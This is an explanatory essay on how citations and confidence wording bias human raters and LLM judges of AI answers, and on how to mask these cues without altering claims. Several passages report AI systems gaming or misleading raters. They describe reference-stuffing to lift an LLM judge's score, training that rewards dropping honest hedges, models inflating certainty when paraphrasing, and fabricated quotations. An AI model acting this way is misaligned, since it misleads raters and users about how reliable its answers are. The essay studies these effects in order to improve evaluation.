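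Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on ResearchQA, a set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level expertise. The effects went in the same directions but were larger, with a loss of 6.5 points for count and a gain of 11.7 for diversity. These answers had numbered citations and a reference list, and sometimes the two didn't match. Answers lost 10.1 points for each standard deviation of extra mismatches. A number that leads to no reference is a real defect, so those raters were using citations as information. With only 169 comparisons, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

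### Why the two groups of voters differ

The two studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Miroyan and colleagues say they counted cited sources, and an answer with more sources would usually score higher on diversity too. Hou and colleagues found that diversity raises ratings, and that extra citations lower them once diversity is held fixed. Both groups of voters could like a wide range of sources, while the researchers who voted in Hou and colleagues' study also disliked repeated citations of the same papers.

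The platforms also differed in how systems got their sources. Each Search Arena system ran its own search, so a longer list of links could reflect a better search. On SciArena both models worked from the same excerpts, so an extra citation is weak evidence of how much the system found and may only mean that the model attached more names to each sentence. SciArena citations also give an author and a year, so four of them after a sentence make it harder to read than four small numbers would.

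Voters in both settings could open the sources, so access alone doesn't explain the difference, but expertise might. A researcher often knows the cited papers and can notice a poor choice without clicking. Search Arena's voters asked about topics from market trends to fictional characters, and many probably didn't know whether a given blog was a good source for the claim.

The statistical controls also differ. Hou and colleagues adjusted for length, content that the other answer lacked, the models that wrote the answers, and the field and type of question. Their estimate is therefore closer to the effect of the citations themselves, though they too warn that it is a correlation. A clean test would show both kinds of voter the same answers, with the number of citations randomly set to two or eight.

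The comparison suggests that the effect of hiding citations depends on who the raters are. Hiding the number of citations from members of the public probably removes a misleading cue, but hiding all citations from specialists would also stop them from catching poorly chosen sources and sources that don't match the claims.

### LLM judges and stuffed references

If raters reward citations, a developer might raise a model's score by adding references to every answer. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), using a benchmark in which an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared answers from a small Llama 3 model with those of a fixed competitor. In one version, they sorted the questions into eleven broad subjects, collected genuine references for each subject, and added them to the end of every answer. In a more careful version, they found five to seven references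 that fitted each of GPT-4's answers to the same questions and spread them through the small model's answers in a formal academic style.

Adding references lowered the model's score instead of raising it, by 49% when they were at the end and by 48% when they ran through the text. The judge often called the citations "unnecessary" and gave them as its reason for the lower score. In a separate experiment with another model's answers, changing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by only 13%.

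Many of the benchmark's subjects were technical, such as web development and cybersecurity, and a list of academic references looks out of place after a piece of code. The test shows that this judge didn't reward references indiscriminately, but not how it would treat one plausible citation beside a false claim. Feuer and colleagues think a more precise attack might still succeed.

Some experiments suggest that citations can mislead AI judges. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply. When researchers added statements of authority to wrong answers, the models stayed fairly accurate on data about human preferences but were more easily swayed on factual questions. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 first judged correctly, then switched to the wrong answer, which had a citation. *Authority,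 Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found that citations made language models less accurate about factual claims, including some they would otherwise have got right. Its benchmark does not yet cover the larger frontier models.

Hou and colleagues tested which features of a reference affect LLM judges' preferences. They gave four judges pairs of ResearchQA answers and damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair, leaving its text unchanged. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Keeping the titles and years but attaching the web addresses to the wrong papers lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges.

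Wrong link addresses are a serious fault for a reader who wants to check a claim, because each link leads to a different paper from the one named. The list still looks normal, and the judges could not open the links. An LLM judge without web access can respond only to how a citation looks, so hiding the links from it removes little evidence. Hou and colleagues suggest giving such judges tools to read the cited documents.

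### Hiding the authority and keeping the evidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources made people rely more on an AI system's correct answers and less on its wrong ones, so masking should preserve some access to sources. But in Li and Aral's experiment, people's trust rose as much for links that led nowhere as for working ones. The effect may depend on whether people read the page or only notice the link.

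One partial mask replaces each citation with the passage that is supposed to support the claim. The interface hides the publisher's name and shows one box per claim, however many citations the answer had. In the earlier Eiffel Tower reply, the box beside "Gustave Eiffel's company built it" would contain the relevant sentence from the linked page, without the words "City of Paris". The boxes beside the other three claims would say that the answer gave no source.

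Raters who are shown the cited passage can see when a citation is irrelevant. Search Arena's voters would have had to open the page and search it to find this out. Hou and colleagues similarly recommend collecting preference data with reading tools that bring up the key passages of a source.

With this mask, a tool has to select the passage, and it could pick the wrong sentence or cut off a qualification in the next one, so raters need a way to ask for more of the surrounding text. The passage can also be false. A page that repeats the wrong opening date for the Eiffel Tower would support the claim, and a rater who sees only that page might mark the claim accurate. The instructions should therefore distinguish whether the source supports a claim from whether the claim is true.

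Hiding the publisher's name also removes useful information, since a medical journal deserves more credit than a company selling supplements. It is less clear that ordinary voters use names this way. After adjusting for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that answers linking to technology sites, community blogs and social media won slightly more often, and answers linking to Wikipedia slightly less often. Some of these preferences may be sensible. In one sports news example, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information. A passage mask should therefore keep the source's date visible and reveal the publisher after the rater has given a verdict.

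The other partial mask is a staged reveal, which hides the links until the rater has recorded a verdict on the content. This makes rating slower. Anyone can look up when the Eiffel Tower opened, but a rater may be unable to check a claim about an obscure experiment without the cited paper. Forcing a verdict in such cases would produce guesses, so the rater needs an "I can't tell" option.

| Interface | What lends authority before the verdict | Evidence before the verdict | Main drawback |
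|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform citation style | Number of links and names of sources | The links | Leaves most of the influence in place |
| Passage without publisher | Little beyond the presence of a passage | The supporting text and its date | Depends on choosing a fair passage |
| Links after the verdict | Nothing | Whatever the rater finds | Slow, and hard for specialist claims |
| Citations never shown | Nothing | Whatever the rater finds | Raters can't judge the citations at all |

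Hiding the links looks like the better choice for everyday facts, because raters can check those with a quick search, but the cited passage is more useful for specialist questions. Leaving links visible and trusting raters to open them seems weak, because participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues seldom looked. Paid raters with clear instructions may do better. The raters who examined AI search engines for Liu and colleagues opened the citations because that was their task.

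### What a model stops learning if raters never see citations

Suppose two answers have the same sentences, but one links to a page that supports the main claim and the other links to a page that doesn't exist. If all citations are hidden, raters see identical text and pick each answer about half the time. The best-fitting gap between their reward-model scores is then ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.

When raters can't see citations, the AI system isn't rewarded for linking to a real page, attaching the link to the right claim, or choosing a reliable source over a poor one, and it isn't penalized for fabricating a reference. Hiding citations does remove the incentive to pad an answer with irrelevant links, but if a developer also rewards short answers, the system could learn to leave out useful citations along with the irrelevant ones.

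Hiding citations would also miss a chance to learn where people think they belong. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, gathered 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged with a problem, such as vague wording or a medical claim in need of a source. They sorted the sentences into eight categories, paired sentences from different categories, and had 402 people choose which sentence in each pair needed a citation more. After they removed faulty items, 2,596 pairs remained.

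People wanted citations for medical sentences more than for any other category, choosing them over vague sentences 75.9% of the time and over unclear ones 66.3% of the time. They chose sentences containing numbers in 61.9% of the pairs where one appeared. Ando and Harada also say people typically want citations for sentences with personal names, but people chose these only 51.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random choices.

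Given these preferences, the Eiffel Tower reply has its citation in the wrong place. It links a source for the company that built the tower but not for the opening date or the height, which are the kind of numbers people want to check. If the link is hidden, raters can't object to where it was placed.

The eleven language models that Ando and Harada tested were only moderately good at predicting the human choices, and the best agreed with people 62.7% of the time. All eleven chose sentences with numbers less often than people did. GPT-5 chose them 61.6% of the time, very close to the human rate, and Mistral Small 48.0%. Most models put too much weight on sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked as needing a citation, probably because that label is common in their training text.

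Training can improve some of this. Ando and Harada used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected examples without a separate reward model. Across five models, agreement with people improved by an average of 5.8% over its starting level. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, improved by 11.8%, while Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would agree, and 62.7% agreement could already be close to the limit.

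A developer who uses a staged reveal could ask raters, once the citations appear, whether each claim needs a source and whether any source cited for it supports it. The developer could then reward the system for accurate, well-placed citations without letting citations raise the score of a false claim.

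## When is a rater better off not knowing how sure the answer sounds?

A rater who correctly weighs how confident an answer sounds will, on average, judge at least as well with that wording as without it. Hiding the wording helps when raters give it the wrong weight, or when it no longer indicates whether answers are correct. Both problems seem to be common. In one recent test of five AI models, hedges were so weakly related to errors that a rater whose own checks were right 70% of the time would have gained nothing from reading them.

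### What a cue is worth

In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell proved a theorem about comparing sources of information. It implies that extra information can't lower the expected result of someone who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule and then picks the best option, because that person could always ignore it. If the word "definitely" is useless, an ideal rater gives it no weight and loses nothing by reading it.

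An invented example shows what a cue can add and how it can become harmful. An AI system gives 1,000 answers, and its wording goes some way with the truth:

| Wording | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Hedged | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| All answers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A rater looks up each claim and reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong and however it is worded.

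With the wording masked, the rater follows the check and gets 700 verdicts right, or 70%. Knowing that 60% of the answers are correct doesn't help, because the check fails 280 wrong answers and 180 correct ones, so an answer that fails is still more likely to be wrong.

The rater can do better when the wording is visible. Among the 600 confident answers, the check fails 84 of the 120 wrong ones and 144 of the 480 correct ones. A confident answer that fails the check is therefore still more likely to be correct than wrong, so the rater should accept all 600, which is right 480 times. Among the 400 hedged answers, the check passes 84 correct and 84 wrong ones, and it fails 36 correct and 196 wrong ones. Following the check there is right 84 + 196 = 280 times. The total is 760 right out of 1,000, or 76%, which is six points higher than with the wording hidden.

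Now suppose training makes the system sound confident on every answer without making it more accurate. A rater who still trusts confident wording accepts all 1,000 answers and is right 600 times, or 60%, which is ten percentage points worse than the masked rater.

These results are explained by the rule that confident wording should overrule a check only when the wording is more reliable than the check. Suppose confident answers are right with probability p and the check is right with probability q. If a confident answer fails the check, the odds that it is correct are p(1 − q) to (1 − p)q, so it is more likely to be correct than wrong only if p is greater than q.

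How useful the cue is therefore depends on the rater. A rater whose checks are right 85% of the time should ignore this system's wording, because accepting every confident answer and rejecting every hedged one would lower their accuracy to 76%.

The rule also shows how much inflation it takes for the wording to do harm. If the system switches to confident wording on three-eighths of the answers it used to hedge, chosen at random, it gives 750 confident answers, of which 525 (70%) are correct. Accepting them all is then no better than checking them, and with any further inflation the masked rater does better.

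Even the rater who scores 76% ignores the result of the check for 600 of the 1,000 answers. The verdicts on those answers simply match the wording, so a developer could get them from a program that detects confident words. If the rater works with masked text, the developer can still combine each verdict with the wording afterwards and reach the same 76%, as long as the developer knows how often confident answers are right.

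### Overreacting and double counting

Blackwell's guarantee covers people who update correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) examines people who don't, and finds that overreacting to a cue is much more dangerous than underreacting. Someone who underreacts moves from the starting belief toward the correct one but stops short, so they may miss some of the cue's benefit but never do worse than with no cue. Someone who overreacts can do worse, and the loss can grow without limit as the stakes rise.

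Whitmeyer gives a numerical example that fits a rater well. Suppose accepting a true claim earns 20 points, accepting a false one loses 30, and rejecting a claim earns nothing. Accepting then makes sense only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. The rater starts out thinking it is 50% likely. A favorable cue should raise this to 56.25%, which is still too low to accept, but the rater overreacts, moves to 62.5% and accepts. This loses about 1.9 points on average (0.5625 × 20 − 0.4375 × 30). Without the cue, the rater would have rejected the claim and lost nothing.

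Seeing hedges does no harm to a rater who only partly trusts them. The case for hiding confidence wording depends on raters reading too much into it.

People can also overreact because they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a rater vaguely remembers reading that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, and the AI system's training text included the same mistaken page. If the AI says the tower "definitely" opened in 1899, the rater may take this as a second opinion, although both beliefs come from one source. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. They show that an AI recommendation makes a person's decisions worse exactly when the harm from misusing it exceeds the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge.

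In their model, the result depends on how much of the AI system's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, even someone who double counts the shared information benefits from the recommendation. With a medium overlap, a weak AI system does harm, so it is best to withhold its recommendation until the system improves. With a large overlap, showing the recommendation is never best. The model covers whole recommendations, not their wording, but the same reasoning suggests that a confident tone is most misleading when the rater and the AI system have learned from the same sources.

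### Do models hedge when they are wrong?

In the worked example, confident answers were right 80% of the time and hedged ones 30%. The wording of real models' answers can be much less informative. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models in *Wrong with Confidence*, asking each question once in full and once without a detail needed to answer it. One question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its incomplete version asked only about "this chief". The researchers didn't ask the models to state their confidence, so the hedges are ones that an ordinary user would see.

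The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without a hedge. The models' wording had an AUROC of 0.56, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a 56% chance of sounding less sure than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

Answers without a hedge were right 59.8% of the time, so by the rule from the worked example, a rater should let the absence of a hedge overrule their own check only if that check is right less often than that. A hedge should overrule the check only if the check is right less than 64.0% of the time. A rater whose check is right 70% of the time should therefore ignore whether an answer is hedged. A rater who relied on the hedges alone, rejecting hedged answers and accepting the rest, would have been right about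 60% of the time.

These figures come from unusually hard conditions, since half the questions were incomplete, and the five models don't include the strongest commercial ones. Still, the incomplete questions show how a guess can look like knowledge. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, they mentioned the missing context only 27 times out of 471. They hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions about as often as wrong answers to complete ones.

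The models used assertive words like "definitely" in only 2.1% of their wrong answers. Removing confidence markers would have changed very little here, because most of the errors were already in plain or mildly hedged sentences.

A model's hedges might still be useful if their meaning were unusual but consistent. For example, if a model said "perhaps" when its answers were quite stable, a developer could learn what the word meant for that model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer the same question many times and counted how often the new answers contradicted the original. If 2 of 10 new answers contradict a sentence, the model's internal confidence in that sentence is 80%. They averaged this figure over all the sentences containing a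 given marker, such as "perhaps".

The averages were fairly accurate for new questions of the same kind. For GPT-5, a marker's average was off by 0.11 on those questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.26 on a different set of questions. The averages for different markers were also close together, so a model's "probably" and "I think" often meant nearly the same thing.

The models seemed to rank their markers consistently, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, the average correlation between rankings on different sets of questions was 0.88. It fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. An interface that standardizes confidence by giving each phrase its own number would need to change those numbers with the subject, and many of the differences between them would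 be meaningless. The test also measured whether a model's answers are stable, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### How people weigh the wording

People react strongly to these weak signals. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 25 people much the same test that Rathi and colleagues later used, with hard questions about capital cities. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedge.

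They also relied on plain openings like "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time. These rates are probably too high for paid raters, who can check the answer, and Rathi and colleagues found only 66% reliance on confident phrases in English. But if raters trust plain statements as much as confident ones, masking isn't enough. A masked rater who trusts every plain statement in the worked example would score 60%, the same as the rater who trusted the inflated wording. The masked rater gets to 70% only by doing the check, so the interface has to require a verdict on each claim and give the rater time to reach it.

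Accurate hedges can be useful. In the puzzle experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the researchers hedged only the wrong moves. This made people accept those moves much less often, without significantly reducing how often they accepted correct ones.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty worked much less well. The researchers added one whenever the model spread its reported belief widely enough over the possible pieces. Of the moves hedged this way, 69% were wrong, but the model was wrong on about 64% of all moves in this part of the study, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. People also accepted far fewer of the correct moves that these hedges flagged.

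The best single measure of the effect is how much more often people accepted correct moves than wrong ones:

| What people read | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the piece, no hedge | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |

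The drop from 21.5 to 10.0 points wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model's hedges were worse than none, but it gives no sign that they helped. People who saw hedges may also have taken the lack of one as reassurance. When the model failed to flag a wrong move, they accepted it slightly more often than the group that saw no hedges (62% against 56%).

More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily fix this. In the large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI system more often without making them better at finding its errors. Showing it for the relations stated in an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less. This is a serious drawback in a rating interface, because a program that reads the answer's wording can't do the rater's research.

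### Learning a speaker's record

Psychologists have studied the same problem with human advisers and witnesses. According to the confidence heuristic, people assume that whoever sounds surer knows more. The rival view, the calibration hypothesis, is that people trust speakers whose confidence matches their accuracy and penalize those who are confident but wrong.

In two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The less confident witness could even seem more credible afterward. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (2008), MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, and concluded that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well a witness's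 confidence matches the facts.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when that evidence is missing. They had 377 people, mostly students, guess the weight of strangers from photographs. After guessing, each person received an estimate from a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% sure, and either always right or always wrong. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first guess toward the adviser's estimate, where 100% means adopting it.

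| Feedback on the adviser | Sure adviser | Unsure adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free after every photograph | 72% | 63% | 82% | 53% |
| None | 93% | 60% | 77% | 79% |

With feedback, people followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones, and the difference between sure and unsure advisers wasn't significant. Without feedback, an adviser's confidence had a large effect on whether people followed the advice, and accuracy made no difference.

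Another group could give up a lottery ticket to get feedback. Only 35% of people with a sure adviser ever did so, compared with 53% of people with an unsure one, so people checked least when an unnoticed error would persuade them most. Checking takes raters time, so they might also check less when an answer sounds sure. That would fit with the finding by Hosking and colleagues that raters report fewer errors in assertive outputs.

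Feedback can quickly teach people to adjust to an AI system's habits. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, one group saw an AI system that used confident phrases only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, and learned the result after each of 50 questions. Within about 20 questions, they relied on nearly all the confident answers and almost none of the hedged ones. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants.

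Early overconfidence had lasting effects. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, followed by 30 questions with accurate wording. They made the right choice 76% of the time in the first 20 questions and 86% of the time in the next 30, compared with 98% in those later questions for a group that had started with five hedged right answers. The overconfident answers also made people rely slightly more on hedged ones, even though every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

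*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports more encouraging results with numerical confidence. Its 200 participants had to say whether an AI system had correctly judged which color of dots was most common. The colors were equally common, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. With an overconfident system, participants were right 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. That system was overconfident in the same way throughout, while the one Zhou and colleagues used changed after 20 questions, which may explain why participants found it harder to recover from its early errors.

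When high confidence meant the AI system was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn this in 50 rounds. By the end, most of them gave the stated confidence almost no weight.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI system's stated confidence, v is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right, b is the person's general trust in it and w is the weight they give to its confidence. At the start, the average participant thought the system was about 65% likely to be right when it stated 50%. After each round, the person compares the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with v and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference. A rater who never finds out whether the answer was right can't make this comparison, so b and w keep their starting values.

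### Can raters learn the record of an anonymous model?

Ordinary rating work is close to the condition without feedback. The rater submits a preference without learning whether it was right, and often the developer doesn't know the right answer either. The interface also hides which model wrote each answer, so the rater can't track how accurate each model is.

Feedback on questions with known answers would teach raters only the average accuracy of all the models in the pool. Suppose a careful model and a bluffing model give equally many confident answers, and the careful model's are right 95% of the time and the bluffing model's 65%. A rater who learns the average, 80%, and whose own check is right 70% of the time should accept every confident answer. This rater is right 80% of the time but gives both models a perfect score on these answers.

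A masked rater who follows the check is right only 70% of the time, but passes 68% of the careful model's answers and 56% of the bluffing model's. The masked verdicts are individually less accurate, but together they show which model is better, which matters more for testing and training models.

Showing the models' names would let raters learn each model's track record, but a name is also an authority cue. A developer could instead give each model a stable code name, such as "Model K", and give raters feedback on a few dozen questions with known answers. The experiments suggest that this could work while the model stays the same. Raters would have to relearn its record after each update, and a record on geography questions might not hold for medical ones.

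### When ratings change the wording

Ratings can also make the confidence wording itself less useful. Zhou and colleagues found that models used more hedges than confidence markers before training on human feedback, and that the reverse was true afterward. They also gave a publicly available reward model short openings of answers about capital cities. It scored plain openings at 4.03 on average, confident ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

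The pattern was much weaker in the human preference data behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and confidence markers were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The raters seem to have disliked hedges without particularly favoring words like "definitely". Even a small dislike rewards a model for dropping its hedges, including those that mark real doubt.

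Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this kind of problem in general, with examples such as websites that adjust their pages to rank higher in search results. The more a decision depends on a signal, the more people manipulate it and the less it reveals. In one of their illustrations, a signal would deserve a weight of 1 if nobody manipulated it. A decision-maker who keeps adjusting the weight to match the latest data might settle at 0.7, but would do better to commit to a lower weight, such as 0.6. People would then manipulate the signal less, and the decision-maker would have to stay at 0.6 even though the data would now justify a weight of about 0.75.

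Masking gives the wording zero weight, but under this theory a signal that still carries some information should get more. A developer could come closer to the recommended weight by collecting masked verdicts and giving the wording a small fixed weight in a formula, which would be much easier than getting raters to apply a weight of exactly 0.6 in their heads. The theory also assumes that the decision-maker weighs the signal sensibly, and the hedge experiments suggest that many people don't.

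Courts have faced a similar choice about eyewitness confidence. In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court as the man who raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. But when she first picked out his photograph, she hesitated for almost five minutes and said, "I think this is the guy." She became sure only after police told her things that seemed to confirm her choice. Wixted and Wells use the case in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017) to argue that the jury should have heard about her initial hesitation.

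Their review finds that a witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy if police record it at the first identification and run the lineup properly. Among other things, the officer in charge must not know which person is the suspect. Later confidence is much less reliable. A comment like "Good, you identified the suspect" raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses by about one standard deviation, a large effect, and that of accurate witnesses by less. Witnesses who hear such a comment also misremember how sure they were at first.

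Some US courts responded by telling juries to give confidence little or no weight. Wixted and Wells think this is a mistake, because a hesitant first identification is a strong warning that the witness may have the wrong person. They want juries to use the witness's first statement of confidence and distrust later ones.

For AI answers, this suggests replacing inflated wording with a confidence estimate that ratings haven't rewarded. One option is to ask the model for its confidence separately. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, GPT-4.1 assigned its moves an average probability of 97% as it made them, but it was right only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, its confidence in the piece it had chosen averaged 55%, close to its real accuracy. But on the moves that participants judged, these separate estimates distinguished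 right from wrong no better than chance.

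## How can these cues be hidden without changing what the answer says?

The safest way to mask an answer is to cut only the words that express the speaker's doubt or confidence, leave the rest unchanged, and tell the rater that confidence wording is hidden. Having a language model rewrite the answer in neutral language is easier but riskier. In one test, models told to keep a sentence's certainty the same still changed it about 40% of the time.

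In the invented sentence "I'm fairly sure ibuprofen may raise blood pressure in some adults (link)," a masking tool can hide "I'm fairly sure," which expresses the speaker's doubt, and the link, which is an authority cue. It has to keep "may" and "in some adults," which look like hedges but belong to the claim, because ibuprofen doesn't raise everyone's blood pressure. If the tool removes them, the rater sees "Ibuprofen raises blood pressure in adults" and may mark the answer down for a sweeping statement it doesn't contain.

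### Finding the cues

One way to tell the speaker's doubt from a limit on the claim is to put "It is certain that" in front of the sentence. "It is certain that ibuprofen may raise blood pressure in some adults" makes sense, because an expert with no doubts could still say it. "It is certain that the tower is probably 330 metres tall" sounds wrong, because "probably" only expresses doubt.

Matching words against a list isn't enough to apply this test. The twelve hedges in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* include "may" but nothing that matches "fairly sure", so on the ibuprofen sentence that list would wrongly flag "may" and miss "fairly sure". A longer list would catch "fairly sure" but would still treat every "may" the same way. In "The museum may be open on Mondays", the word does express the speaker's doubt, since anyone who knew the opening hours would say yes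 or no.

*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) gives human annotators one label for how confident a speaker sounds and another for hedges. "Without a doubt" gets a high confidence label, while "up to" in "a grant of up to NIS 4,000" counts as a hedge, as do words like "often" and "approximately". A masking tool built on these labels could hide the confidence phrases and keep the hedges, since removing "up to" would turn a maximum into an exact amount. It would still need the "certain" test for words like "may".

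Analyzing grammar also helps. Tran, Mai and Le (2026) faced a similar problem in *CREDENCE* when they looked for sentences that contain more than one claim. In a sample of 200 claims, searching for words such as "and" and "because" had a false-positive rate of 19%, against 4% for a method that analyzed each sentence's structure. A language model can also use context, as long as it only marks the words and a simple program deletes them.

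The tool should leave a phrase in place when it's unclear whether the phrase is part of the claim. If the tool misses an "I think", the rater sees what they would have seen without masking, but if it cuts a "may" that belongs to the claim, the rater judges a different claim.

### Deleting, marking or converting

Once the tool has found the cues, it can treat them in three ways. The 75% here is an illustrative translation of "fairly sure":

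| Method | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
| Silent deletion | Ibuprofen may raise blood pressure in some adults. |
| Visible mark | (confidence hidden) Ibuprofen may raise blood pressure in some adults. (source hidden) |
| Common scale | Ibuprofen may raise blood pressure in some adults. Stated confidence: 75%. Sources: 1. |

Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on plain statements about as much as on confident ones, so silently deleting a hedge makes an answer sound surer than it was. Deleting "definitely" changes little, so hedged answers gain the most from silent deletion, including those where the model was rightly unsure. A visible mark shows raters that the plain wording comes from the interface. This is an inference from how people read plain statements, and a developer should test it by giving raters the same claims with and without the mark and comparing how many they accept.

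The mark should appear on every claim, even those where the tool cut nothing. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged far more often than they used words like "definitely", especially when they were wrong. A mark that appeared only where the tool had cut something would therefore be a cue itself, usually meaning that the speaker had hedged.

Search Arena's uniform citation style left the number of links visible and had no significant effect on votes, so a single "source hidden" mark per claim is also better than one for each link. If the interface shows the supporting passage instead, it should copy the passage directly from the source, because models sometimes make up quotations. In *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), six models quoted the articles they cited in answers to veterinary questions. Mistral Small 4 made up more than 14% of its quotations, while Gemini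 3.1 Pro made up almost none.

Models express confidence in so many phrases that converting them to a common scale takes an extra step, which is merging the equivalent ones. Liu and Cohan gave a language model a list of hedges and told it to reduce each group of equivalents to one short form. Their instructions merge "could possibly" with "could potentially", keep "not certain" and "uncertain" separate, and shorten "might seem to likely be possibly related" to "might seem". Merging makes a table of phrases and probabilities much shorter, but it loses some distinctions between degrees of doubt before anyone assigns a number. The tool also has to set aside hedges that are part of the claim before it converts the rest, or "may raise blood pressure" will turn into a low confidence score.

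Another option is to express every claim with the same level of confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model rewrite a sentence at a chosen level of confidence, using phrases from a list and keeping the facts. A developer could use this prompt to rewrite every answer at the same level. Raters would then see a level of confidence that the original answer didn't express, and keeping the facts intact would depend on the rewriting model following its instructions.

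### What goes wrong when a model does the rewriting

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models follow such instructions. Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and also rewrote the findings as news and the radiology sentences for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its new version, with neither labeled, and picked the one that sounded more certain.

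Even a plain paraphrase of a scientific finding changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. For versions written as news, the highest rate was 75.3%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one radiology example, Qwen3 8B took a lung disease that was a possible explanation for what the scan showed and presented it as the cause.

The researchers then added instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. With all three, the average share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the instructions mostly corrected the tilt toward certainty. Larger models weren't reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the findings it rewrote as news.

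These figures are rough, because people don't agree much on which of two texts sounds surer. In a check with 129 annotators, agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average opinion better than a typical individual did. The rates were lower when models reworked whole documents, at 15% to 25% of claims in research abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in radiology reports. However, the researchers haven't validated that version of the measure against human judgments. Still, a masking tool would run on so many answers that even a 2% error rate would put altered claims in front of raters every day.

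Mistakes in rewriting are also hard to find. A neutral version of the ibuprofen sentence is supposed to lose "I'm fairly sure", so a checker can't tell from a change in overall certainty whether "may" was removed too. Cutting is easy to check because a program can put the cut words back and compare the result with the original, character by character. A simple rule can fix the capital letter at the start of a sentence. Someone should still read a sample of the output, since clumsy sentence templates seem to have caused many of the judge's errors in the pilot by Datta and Baitalik.

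If some rewriting is unavoidable, the instructions can at least forbid changes to the risky words. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a model edited the style of scientific papers and was told not to change any hedge or intensifier, such as "may", "suggests", "only" or "significantly". Because the model might not follow these rules, the researchers measured how often it did. Asking a model to repair its own output is less promising. Tran and colleagues found that about 4% of such repairs on one benchmark left the output with more faulty claims than before.

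### Checking that the claim survived

The most obvious automatic check is a similarity score, and it fails on exactly the words that matter. Many such scores come from embeddings, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) compared versions of a claim with the sentence "Alice's clearance is admin", where a score of 1 would mean identical lists:

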